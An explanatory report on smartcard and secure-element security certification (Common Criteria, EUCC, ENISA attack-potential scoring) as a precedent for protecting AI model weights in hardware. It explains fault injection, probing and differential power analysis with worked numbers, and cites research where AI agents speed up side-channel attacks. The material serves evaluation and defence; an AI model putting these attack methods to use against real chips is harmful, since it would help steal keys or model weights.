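# Smartcard and secure-element certification as a precedent for hardware protection of AI model weights

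## What is protected, and what a security certificate says

Smartcard certification checks whether a security chip keeps its secrets when an attacker has it on a workbench. The manufacturer gives the chip to an independent laboratory, whose staff try to extract its keys. A certification body then reviews their work and issues a certificate if the chip has resisted the attacks. These small chips, such as those in bank cards and passports, are called secure elements. Engineers often use the term for a stack of parts. *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists these parts as a secure integrated circuit, an execution environment and at least one application.

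Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, also hold a secret that attackers want, namely the model weights. The weights sit in data centres, often on rented machines whose operators the companies may not fully trust. Several kinds of hardware are meant to protect the weights there, but a buyer needs some reason to believe that the protection works. Smartcard certification is an established example of how an industry can provide that reason when attackers have physical access to the hardware.

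### Model weights and the limits of encryption

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The argument for treating theft as a complete loss is that weights cost far more to make than to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and research that went into them. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan by which the numbers fit together, and the thief may be able to infer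 it from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer's usage monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they do not restrict a thief who runs the model elsewhere. The developer also cannot retrieve the stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

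Encryption works well for weights on a disk or crossing a network, because a thief who copies the encrypted file without its key has nothing useful. But the weights normally have to be decrypted when the model runs, because the processor multiplies the user's input by them, layer after layer, to produce an answer. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require. So the weights have to be unencrypted somewhere inside the machine for as long as the model is in service, which for a commercial product means around the clock. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read them out of memory.

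Encryption therefore leaves hardware to control who can obtain the key and who can see the weights once they are decrypted. Any component that does this becomes a trust anchor, meaning that the rest of the system's security depends on the assumption that it behaves correctly. There are three main candidates.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-protected device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations with them. A server sends the module data to sign or decrypt, the module sends back the result, and the key stays inside. Of the three candidates, it is the most similar to a smartcard chip, doing a similar job in a much larger housing. An HSM can hold the key to an encrypted file of weights and use it only under conditions the owner has set. However, it does not run the model, and its protection ends once another machine receives the decrypted weights.

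A processor enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, protects some of what remains. The processor isolates the enclave from the machine's operating system and operator. Protecting data this way while a program uses it is called confidential computing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an encryption engine scrambles data before it goes out to memory and unscrambles it only when the computation needs it. The processor also switches off debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run. Intel and AMD both sell processors with these functions. The owner of the weights still needs to know that a distant machine is running an enclave with the right program in it. Attestation lets the owner check this remotely before sending any secret, because the hardware produces a signed statement of what it is and what code it runs.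 The signature can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret, so the processor, like a smartcard, has to keep a short key inside a chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore list, among the things a cloud provider must guarantee, that nobody has extracted the private key at the root of the scheme.

Large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips separate from the main processor, so the weights must be sent to them. A confidential-computing GPU is an accelerator that extends enclave protection to its own work. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally, keeps the plain values in its own memory and encrypts whatever it sends out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give NVIDIA's H100 as an example and describe two arrangements. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights. In the other, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights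 and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so the owner has to trust both chips.

### Common Criteria through one bank-card chip

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard for evaluating security claims about products. It gives developers a language for making these claims and independent laboratories a procedure for checking them. People apply it to many kinds of hardware and software, and it has no fixed list of features that a secure product must have. A new edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026 with mostly corrections and revised terminology, but the product certificates described here rest on earlier editions.

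The ST31R480, a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, received a certificate in 2026 under the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The register entry *ST31R480* (2026), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists banking, identity documents, transport and subscription television among the chip's uses.

The *target of evaluation* is the exact product, version and boundary that a certificate covers. Here it is the ST31R480, version A02. The chip needs software to do anything useful, such as work as a bank card or a travel pass, and ENISA's entry places that software outside the evaluation. The certificate therefore covers only the lower layer of the product a cardholder carries. A later evaluation can include the software and reuse the results for the chip.

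A *protection profile* is a reusable statement of threats and security requirements for one type of product. Buyers can cite it without naming a supplier, and competing suppliers can have their products measured against the same text. For security chips the industry has the Security IC Platform Protection Profile, whose version 2.0 BSI (2026), Germany's federal office for information security, certified in February 2026. It requires a chip to resist, among other things:

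- leakage, in which the chip's power use or emissions give away what it is computing;
- physical probing and manipulation of the circuits;
- malfunction that an attacker provokes;
- abuse of functions, such as test modes, that should be out of reach once the chip is in use.

Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales wrote the profile, so the sellers drew up the list of threats that their own products must counter. A laboratory evaluated the profile before BSI certified it, but in such an evaluation the laboratory mainly checks that the threats, objectives and requirements are consistent with one another. Buyers and certification bodies still have to judge whether the list is long enough.

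The *security target* is the corresponding document for one product. It defines the boundary, lists the threats and explains how the chip counters them, and it may claim conformance to a protection profile. It also records what the developer assumes about everything outside the boundary. For example, according to BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), the security target for a similar Infineon chip assumes that the developers of the card's software will handle keys properly and that the card's manufacturer will guard against misuse of the function that loads software onto the chip. If either fails to do so, the card may be insecure even though every statement in the chip's certificate remains true.

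The European certification bodies set out the separate roles in an evaluation in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024). The developer designs the product and supplies the evidence, including design documents and samples. The sponsor, often the developer, requests the evaluation, usually pays for it, and chooses the laboratory after negotiating price and timetable. The laboratory analyses the evidence, tests the product's functions, tries to break its security, inspects the sites where the developer designs and makes it, and writes a technical report. The certification body licenses the laboratories and must approve the scope in the security target before work begins. It then monitors the evaluation and issues the certificate if the product passes.

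ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency, was the certification body for the ST31R480. Its *Certificat EUCC-3090-2026-29* (2026) names STMicroelectronics as both developer and sponsor, and Thales and CNES, the French space agency, as the evaluation centre. STMicroelectronics therefore paid for the examination of its own chip, and the laboratory bears the name of Thales, a group that helped write the industry's protection profile. These facts do not show that anything went wrong, but they do show why the method needs the certification body's supervision. Without it, the laboratory's independence from its customers would rest on its reputation alone.

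A security certificate gives the buyer only limited assurance. In the Infineon case, BSI reports that no attack scenario of high attack potential succeeded. It adds that the result applies only to the named version, used as the guidance prescribes, and that the certificate is neither a guarantee nor an endorsement. The vulnerability assessment does not cover the mathematical strength of the chip's cryptographic algorithms. Because attack methods improve, the certificate expires after five years, and BSI recommends more frequent reassessment, for example every year, to anyone who needs current results.

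### Why the EAL number is not enough

Sellers tend to quote a certificate by its evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7 and sets the evidence and checking that an evaluation requires. Higher levels mainly require fuller design descriptions, tighter control over the development process, more thorough functional testing and, at the top, formal verification of the design, so the number is not mainly a measure of strength. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) builds the levels from 26 families of requirement, and only one, AVA_VAN, covers the search for exploitable weaknesses.

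AVA_VAN stands for vulnerability analysis. The evaluator looks for possible ways into the product, then runs penetration tests to learn whether an attacker of a stated strength could use them. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) calls this strength the attack potential and defines it as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability, based on factors such as the attacker's expertise and resources. Evaluators score it in points, and on the smartcard scale 31 or more counts as high. AVA_VAN has five levels, and each EAL sets a minimum level.

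| Evaluation assurance level | Vulnerability analysis included | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

A developer may go beyond the minimum by replacing one component with a stricter one from the same family, or by adding a component that the package lacks. The standard calls this augmentation, and sellers commonly shorten it to a plus sign. *EUCC Certificates* (2025), from the certification body TrustCB, lists an NXP secure element at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5. A plain EAL4 product has undergone a vulnerability analysis two levels lower, and even a plain EAL5 product, despite its higher number, was tested against a weaker attacker than the NXP chip was. A plus sign alone does not show that a product was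 tested against a stronger attacker, because it can stand for an improvement unrelated to attacks, such as a better procedure for correcting flaws after sale. The ST31R480's certificate lists EAL5 augmented with eleven components, and the one that bears on key extraction is the last, AVA_VAN.5.

The rest of the package has some value for resistance to attack, because an evaluator with detailed design documents can search for vulnerabilities more efficiently than one who has only the chip. Still, someone choosing hardware to withstand a skilled attacker should read the AVA_VAN level first, and then the boundary it applies to.

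Even AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, covers attackers only up to a certain strength. A product can pass with what Common Criteria calls "residual vulnerabilities", which are weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the anticipated one could exploit. That may be acceptable for a bank card, since an attack that costs more than the account contains is not worth mounting. A government that wants a rival's best AI model would be willing to spend more.

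RAND's scale for protecting model weights has five security levels, defined by the attackers a system can probably stop: amateurs at SL1, professional but opportunistic attackers at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. The levels cover an organisation's whole defence, including its staff, buildings and suppliers, so AVA_VAN.5 on one component does not amount to SL5. RAND does, however, call for confidential computing hardware from SL4 upwards.

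Smartcard evaluation developed around a small chip that stores a few short keys, a security boundary small enough to hold in the hand, and an attacker who expects to profit. Which parts of the method carry over to the hardware that guards model weights, where possibly none of these conditions hold?

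## How an attack on a smartcard chip is scored

A chip passes AVA_VAN.5 if the laboratory finds no workable attack that scores below 31 points. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets the scoring rules, which replace the general Common Criteria scoring table for products of this type. The evaluator works out a complete attack, from obtaining the chip to extracting its secret, then rates the effort under six headings and adds up the points, so an easier attack gets a lower total.

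Version 2 of the document now applies. It follows a parent text by European certification bodies, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 binding for EUCC certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025. Certifications already under way could keep version 1.2, so some certificates issued in 2026 may rest on it. Copies of version 2 from February 2025 are marked as drafts, but ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final version 2 as applicable. The revision was small. It clarified who may see a developer's most closely held design information and added a reference to new rules on composite evaluation, in which a laboratory reuses the results for an already certified part.

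### Devising an attack and repeating it

ENISA divides every attack into two phases. *Identification* covers devising the attack, building any special equipment, and demonstrating that the attack succeeds against the product. *Exploitation* is repeating the attack on another copy of the product. The general Common Criteria method has no such division, but smartcard users need it because specialists may take months to work out an attack that takes very little effort to repeat once somebody has published a script.

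The scoring assumes that a second attacker carries out the exploitation, following step-by-step instructions from the first. For a laser attack, the instructions would include where on the chip to aim and when to fire, so the second attacker would not have to search for either. This is a worst case, and ENISA acknowledges that rival criminal groups might not share their methods.

The laboratory does not always have to finish an attack to score it. If an experiment reveals a few bytes of a key, the evaluator must explain how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by further measurement or by trying every remaining possibility, and the complete attack must be realistic.

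The final score adds the points for devising the attack to the points for repeating it, because an attacker who starts with nothing has to do both. The split also matters to a buyer. An attack that scores 24 for devising and 7 for repeating has the same total, 31, as one that scores 17 and 14, but it is far more dangerous once its script is in circulation, because it is easier to repeat.

### The points table

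| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| | Not practical | * | * |
| Expertise | A layman | 0 | 0 |
| | A proficient attacker | 2 | 2 |
| | An expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
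| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | * |
| | Not practical | * | * |
| Samples of the product | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| | Not practical | * | * |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
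| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | Not applicable |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not applicable |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not applicable |
| | Critical | 9 | Not applicable |
| | Not practical (known secrets only) | * | Not applicable |

*Elapsed time* is an estimate of how long the attack would take, which may exceed the time the laboratory spent on it. Evaluators seldom attack a chip for more than three months. They may score an attack as taking more than four months only if their measurements support the extrapolation.

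*Expertise* depends on what the attacker can do unaided. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can devise or adapt attacks, or can operate tools that take more than a manual to learn. The "multiple expert" row is for attacks that need expert skill in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

*Knowledge of the product* measures how closely the developer guards the information that the attack needs. Customers can obtain restricted information by signing a non-disclosure agreement. Only particular teams at the developer have access to sensitive information, and even fewer people have access to information at the critical levels. Exploitation usually scores zero on this factor because the script includes whatever the first attacker learned.

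The score includes the number of *samples* an attacker needs because an attack may destroy chips or work on only some of them. If the developer treats the chip's packaging as part of the product, the difficulty of removing it can add as many as two points for identification and four for exploitation.

*Equipment* depends mainly on the purchase price of each tool:

| Purchase price | Rating | Examples |
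|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | Personal computer, high-end graphics card, bench for electrical glitches |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised | High-end laser workstation, high-end oscilloscope |
| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end focused ion beam (which cuts and rewires circuits), chip reverse-engineering workstation |

The laboratory may reconsider rating a tool as bespoke if attackers can rent it. If an attack needs several similar specialised test benches, the evaluator adds one point.

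*Open samples* are special chips on which the evaluator can run test software or switch off some protections. *Samples with known secrets* let the evaluator set the key or know it in advance. The points for using either kind reflect how hard it would be for a real attacker to get one. The evaluator generally scores the attack both with and without these samples and takes the lower total.

The easiest attack that the laboratory finds then determines the result:

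| Total points | Attack potential the product resists | Highest level of vulnerability analysis it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

### A laser attack before and after hardening

Suppose that an evaluator fires a laser at a chip while it encrypts data. The light causes a calculation error, and the evaluator works out the key by comparing faulty results with correct ones. This is a fault attack, in which someone disturbs a chip so that its errors reveal secrets or make it skip checks. The developer then adds light sensors and makes the chip verify its calculations. The scores for this invented chip might be as follows:

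| Factor | Original: identification | Original: exploitation | Hardened: identification | Hardened: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month: 3 | Under one day: 3 | Over one month: 5 | Under one week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 30: 1 | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 30: 1 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
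| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 5 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Not required: 0 | Not applicable | Not required: 0 | Not applicable |
| **Phase total** | **14** | **9** | **20** | **12** |
| **Attack total** | | **23** | | **32** |

For the original chip, an expert spends three weeks searching for the right place and moment to fire the laser. The work takes a laser bench, developer documents supplied under a non-disclosure agreement, and about 20 chips, some of which the laser destroys. Somebody with ordinary training can then repeat the attack on a similar bench within a day. The attack scores 23 points, so the chip fails AVA_VAN.5 and AVA_VAN.4 but could still pass AVA_VAN.3.

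Against the hardened chip, the search takes more than a month. The expert needs internal design information about the sensors and a reverse-engineering workstation to locate them. The second attacker doesn't need the workstation because the script gives the locations. But hitting the chip without setting off a sensor is delicate, so repeating the attack takes an expert several days. The attack still succeeds, but at 32 points it counts as a residual vulnerability and no longer fails the chip.

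### "Not practical" attacks and shared keys

An asterisk in the points table means that an attacker could not usefully exploit the route. A single asterisk gives the route a high rating, whatever the other rows add up to.

Whether an attack is fast enough to be practical depends on how people use the product. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys, in an online system that deactivates them within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week to extract those keys is not practical, because they are worthless by then. If the card instead holds keys that work across the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where a general limit is necessary, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the life of one generation of cards. The same chip's rating can therefore depend on the issuer's procedure for blocking cards.

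The limit on samples depends on *n*, the number of units the developer expects to make. An attack is not practical to identify if it needs at least 2,000 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation, the limit is the lower of 500 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). The logarithms are to base 10, and the results are rounded down. With 20,000 units, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. For chips that sell in the millions, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply.

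Scoring is much harsher for shared secrets. If identification reveals a master key that every copy of the product holds, the attack generally gets no exploitation points, because the script for the second attacker already contains the key.

In the invented example, this rule would cut the original chip's score from 23 to 14, too low for any rating. The hardened chip would drop from 32 to 20 and pass only AVA_VAN.2. Even an attack that needed more than a month, several kinds of expert, critical design information, more than 100 samples and several bespoke tools would score only 28 points for identification. Almost any practical attack on a shared key will therefore make a chip fail at AVA_VAN.5. The rule is also directly relevant to model weights, because every machine that runs a model needs the same weights.

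The severity makes sense for smartcards because different cards often hold the same keys. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, contrasts them with devices that each have a unique key, where extracting one key compromises one device. O'Donoghue chairs the attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and enclaves. O'Donoghue also points out that a unique key no longer limits the damage to one device if the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the extraction on others.

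### Where the score depends on judgement

Evaluators have to estimate much of what goes into the table. They often do not carry out the full exploitation, and instead record estimates and reasons in their technical report. The boundaries between levels can also be unclear. For example, a procedure may be thoroughly documented and still so difficult that it takes an expert. Laboratory staff may have attack software left over from a similar chip, but they must rate the attack for someone outside the laboratory who does not have that software.

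One such decision can change the outcome, so the developer has a reason to argue for every point. If the design information for the hardened chip were restricted rather than sensitive, its score would fall from 32 to 30 and the chip would fail. The same would happen if a proficient attacker could repeat the attack.

The developer sees the laboratory's reasoning and can challenge the calculation of an attack's score before certification. If the dispute concerns an extrapolated attack time, the laboratory must do extra tests without dropping other planned attacks. The developer, the laboratory and the certification body then discuss the result. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

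A standing expert group tries to keep such decisions consistent. Eurosmart, the industry association that runs the group, says on its page *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* that the members come from certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users, and that the director works for STMicroelectronics. So chip makers, whose products the laboratories evaluate, help to interpret the scoring scale. They bring knowledge that the other members may lack. ENISA observes that manufacturers know where attackers could buy sophisticated tools, and that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market.

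Outsiders can read the points table but cannot easily check how experts apply it, because certification bodies keep the detailed attack descriptions and reference ratings confidential. Eurosmart (2026), responding to a European consultation, argues that attack catalogues must stay protected because they contain attack methods. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but it means buyers must rely on the certification body to keep scores consistent.

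The table also has no row for what the attacker stands to gain, so the buyer has to supply that part of the risk analysis. O'Donoghue adds that people apply the smartcard scale to products it was never meant for, because few accepted alternatives exist. The scale concentrates on physical attacks, its sample counts mean little for an attack over a network, and it deals poorly with attacks that chain several vulnerabilities.

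The general Common Criteria table weights effort differently from the smartcard table, so a score from one has no direct equivalent in the other. In the general table, an attack that takes more than six months scores 19 points for time alone. The smartcard table gives at most 6 points for time spent on identification and 10 for time spent on exploitation.

### Cheaper tools and AI assistance

An attack's score tends to fall over time. ENISA expects computing power to grow, tools to become cheaper and easier to obtain, and new tools to appear. It says the equipment tables will need revision as this happens. If the price of the reverse-engineering workstation in the invented example dropped below €200,000, its rating would normally change from bespoke to specialised. The same hardened chip would then score 30 and fail.

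The score for a new type of attack drops in a similar way. At first it includes points for the time and expertise spent developing the attack. After a date set by the certification body, that work no longer counts, because later attackers can start from a known method.

AI could lower the time and expertise scores further, and experiments published in 2026 show gains in both fault and side-channel attacks. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) studies voltage glitches, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply. The attacker has to find the right voltage, moment and duration, and most combinations do nothing or crash the chip. The researchers, who work for the test-equipment company Keysight, wrote software that learns from each failed attempt, for example by treating a crash differently from a harmless error.

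Hossain and colleagues tried the software on three test boards of the same model. In attacks on encryption and on the order of program steps, it needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than existing optimisation methods, and 26 to 1,237 times less time. It also got past a password check that the existing methods failed to break within 5,000 attempts. Such savings mostly reduce identification time, because the exploitation script already contains the settings. The tests excluded laser attacks, so the figures do not apply directly to the invented example.

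AI has also sped up side-channel attacks, which recover a secret from traces of a computation such as timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. In *Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI*, Gagnerot (2026) reports repeating a published attack on a microcontroller with two protections against power analysis. With help from a language model, Gagnerot had a working version in an hour. An improved version recovered the key from about 10,000 power recordings instead of 15,000, after roughly half a day of Gagnerot's attention and 24 hours of computing. The half-day does not include measuring a chip, because Gagnerot used existing recordings. Gagnerot works for eShard, which sells tools for such analysis.

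The expertise score would fall only if less skilled people could do the same work. Gagnerot, an expert, maintains that an expert is still needed. *SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) comes closer to removing that need. Its agent carries out a standard side-channel assessment from one instruction in ordinary language. It succeeded in 88 to 95 per cent of trials, depending on the language model, and took 253 seconds on average. The data came from smartcards, microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips. A plain agent without the researchers' knowledge base and specialised tools never succeeded, which means that much of the expertise had moved into the software around the model.

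A standard assessment follows a known procedure, but the table reserves its expert level largely for people who can devise or adapt attacks. There is some evidence that AI agents can also adapt attacks. In *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026), an agent changed method when the usual power analysis failed on an encryption circuit, and the correlation it was looking for rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.318. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents found 39 previously unreported ways to measure activity on iPhones, though only through software.

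Even a modest gain from AI would lower the hardened chip's score. If AI cut identification from over a month to under a month, the score would fall from 32 to 30. If it also let a proficient attacker replace the expert in both phases, the score would be 25. But analysis software does not supply a laser bench, fresh samples or a developer's guarded documents, so the points for those would remain. Speed alone also has a limited effect, since cutting identification from just over a month to under an hour removes only five points. The fault experiment, Gagnerot's attack and the encryption-circuit study used test boards, a general-purpose microcontroller and a reprogrammable chip, not certified security chips. They make lower scores likely but do not show how far any particular certified product's score would fall.

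Evaluators can use the same tools, and the rules already cover part of the problem. ENISA has a procedure for scoring attacks that train a machine-learning model on a chip whose secrets the attacker knows. BSI includes guidelines on machine-learning side-channel attacks in AIS 46, part of its evaluation rules. O'Donoghue lists "agentic AI" as a new topic in the rating of software attacks.

Official revisions take time. The parent text of version 2 dates from February 2024, and its European counterpart became binding 22 months later. Eurosmart supports a proposed procedure that would update certification schemes faster than the current legal acts allow. Under the existing table, a laboratory can already give a faster attack a lower score, because the score depends on the time and skill the attack takes now, but it can do so only when a chip comes up for evaluation or reassessment.

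## What the laboratory does to the chip

A laboratory that evaluates a security chip at AVA_VAN.5 studies the maker's design material before it attacks the chip. If the laboratory has never seen the hardened chip from the scoring example, the maker hands over a specification of the interfaces, a description of the security architecture, the detailed design, and the implementation itself (the source code of the built-in software and the description of the circuits). The most closely guarded circuit data may be readable only with the maker's own tools, in which case the evaluator reviews it on the maker's premises.

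This access is the main difference from black-box testing, in which the tester has only the finished product. The Joint Interpretation Library treats reviewing the architecture and the implementation as the key tasks in finding weaknesses. An evaluator with the source code can look for undocumented commands in it, while a black-box tester has to try possible commands one by one. Two bytes identify a smartcard command, which gives 65,536 combinations, and at a hundred attempts a second a tester could try them all in 11 minutes. But ENISA notes that some commands respond only if three further bytes are also right. That makes about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take nearly 350 years to try at the same speed.

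### From a shared catalogue to a test plan

The evaluator starts with a list of every attack known to work on smartcards. Much of the list comes from the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), an expert group that also interprets the scoring scale. JHAS began as an informal industry circle. *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, a presentation Merle gave on the group's behalf, explains that the group's purpose was to make results comparable between laboratories and countries. Attack methods were changing very quickly, and some powerful ones were cheap, so the members worked through standard attacks together and agreed on a score for each. Laboratories could then compare new results with these examples.

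ENISA publishes an outline of each type of attack and its effects, while laboratories get the confidential details from the certification bodies. An evaluator must consider every type in the catalogue but need not carry out every attack, and the certification body must approve the choice of attacks. ENISA also encourages laboratories to look for attacks that the catalogue lacks, so they need research staff. The arrangement spreads knowledge quickly among its members, but a laboratory outside the group cannot learn to do this work from the public outlines.

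After the design review, the evaluator may remove an attack from the list if the code already contains an adequate defence. If the attack is well known, the certification body must first agree with the reasons for removing it, and in case of doubt the attack stays on the list. Some protections therefore pass without a test because an expert has read them and found them sound.

The evaluator may also add attacks that the design suggests. For example, if the code makes only one check before releasing a secret, and a laser pulse is known to reverse the result of such a check, the evaluator may plan to attack it with a laser. The Joint Interpretation Library calls this plan a strategy because the evaluator still has to work out when to fire the laser. Finally, the evaluator adapts general methods to the chip, for example by choosing the step of an encryption at which to measure the chip's power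 use.

For most chips, the claims under test come from the Security IC Platform Protection Profile, which the industry usually cites by its certificate number, BSI-CC-PP-0084. One of these claims, according to Slegers (2017) in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, is that developers can build secure software on the chip. The chip supplies sensors and protected functions, but the card's software has to use them properly, so part of the defence depends on the software's developers. ENISA keeps a public register of such profiles for products at the two highest AVA_VAN levels.

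### Probing, sensors and faults

The most direct attack is to open the package and work on the circuit. The evaluator can use a focused ion beam to cut or add wires inside the chip, then place a fine needle on an internal line to read its data. In some memories, an attacker can also physically read or set individual bits. These attacks can expose a key, or disconnect a protection to make another attack easier. They often work regardless of the chip's software, so the main defences are in the hardware. One is an active shield, a mesh of wires over the circuit that carries a changing signal. If someone cuts the mesh, the signal no longer arrives as expected, and the chip stops working or erases its secrets. Encrypting the memory and internal data lines makes the data a needle picks up less useful.

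Security chips also carry sensors for voltage, clock frequency, temperature and light, because a chip makes errors outside its normal operating range. Without this protection, abnormal conditions may corrupt the chip's memory or switch it from a restricted mode to a privileged one. The evaluator tries to disconnect a sensor, change its behaviour, or find a gap in its coverage, such as a voltage spike too short to register. Designers respond with several overlapping sensors and with routines that check whether the sensors still work.

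Evaluators usually get past the sensors in order to mount a fault attack. They apply a voltage glitch, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at a chosen moment, look for any effect, and then refine the settings. A useful fault may skip an instruction, reverse a yes-or-no decision or change a value on its way from memory to the processor. It can also turn back a counter that limits PIN attempts or, as in the laser example, produce a faulty encryption that reveals the key. The attack need not be reliable, since one success in a hundred attempts may be enough.

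The standard defense is redundancy. The chip makes an important decision twice, repeats or reverses a calculation to verify it, and stores a checksum beside each counter. The attacker then has to cause two matching faults at the right moments. Many cards also disable themselves after detecting an attack, so the attacker loses a sample each time.

### Differential power analysis

Side-channel attacks can leave the chip undamaged. The most important of them, differential power analysis, uses statistics to find a key in measurements that look like noise. Suppose a chip draws two extra units of power whenever a certain internal bit is 1. The bit depends on the input, which the attacker knows, and on one byte of the secret key. The attacker records the power used in eight encryptions with different inputs. For each of the 256 possible guesses at the key byte, the attacker then calculates what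 the bit would have been in each encryption. The table shows two of these guesses, with invented power readings.

| Encryption | Power reading | Bit if guess A is right | Bit if guess B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 53 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average reading when the bit is 1** | | **52** | **51** |
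| **Average reading when the bit is 0** | | **50** | **51** |
| **Difference** | | **2** | **0** |

A single reading doesn't reveal the bit, because the rest of the chip draws power too. Encryption 5 drew 53 units with the bit at 0, and encryption 3 drew only 49 with the bit at 1. Averaging removes most of this variation. Sorting the readings by guess A produces two groups with different averages, while sorting by guess B mixes the 0s and 1s, and the difference disappears. Guess A is therefore the right value for this byte.

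The attacker repeats this for each of the key's 16 bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker has to test only 4,096 guesses in total. Testing every value of the whole 128-bit key would take up to 2^128 guesses, which is infeasible.

On a real chip the difference is much smaller than the noise, so eight recordings would not be enough. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ, the random error in the difference between the two averages is about 2σ/√*n* after *n* recordings. To reduce that error to one-fifth of the true difference δ, the attacker needs *n* = (10σ/δ)² recordings, which is 250,000 when σ = 5 and δ = 0.1. Halving the leak quadruples the number of recordings needed. But at ten recordings a second, an attacker can collect 250,000 in about seven hours, so a smaller leak is rarely a sufficient defence.

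Masking removes the simple relationship. The chip combines the sensitive bit with a fresh random bit, the mask, and handles only the mask and the resulting masked bit. Each of these is 1 half the time whatever the key is, so even the right guess produces a difference of zero. An attacker can still combine two measurements from the same encryption, one from when the chip handles the mask and one from when it handles the masked bit. This higher-order analysis generally takes many more recordings because the noise of both measurements enters the result.

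A laboratory can detect some leaks from a single power recording, without statistical analysis. A simple program for RSA, a widely used public-key method, performs one squaring for each bit of the key and an extra multiplication for each bit that is 1, so the recording can show the key as a pattern of longer and shorter steps. Constant-time code prevents this by performing the same steps whatever the secret is. Programmers can easily miss a case, and the EUCLEAK attack, published in 2024, exploited a missed case in certified chips.

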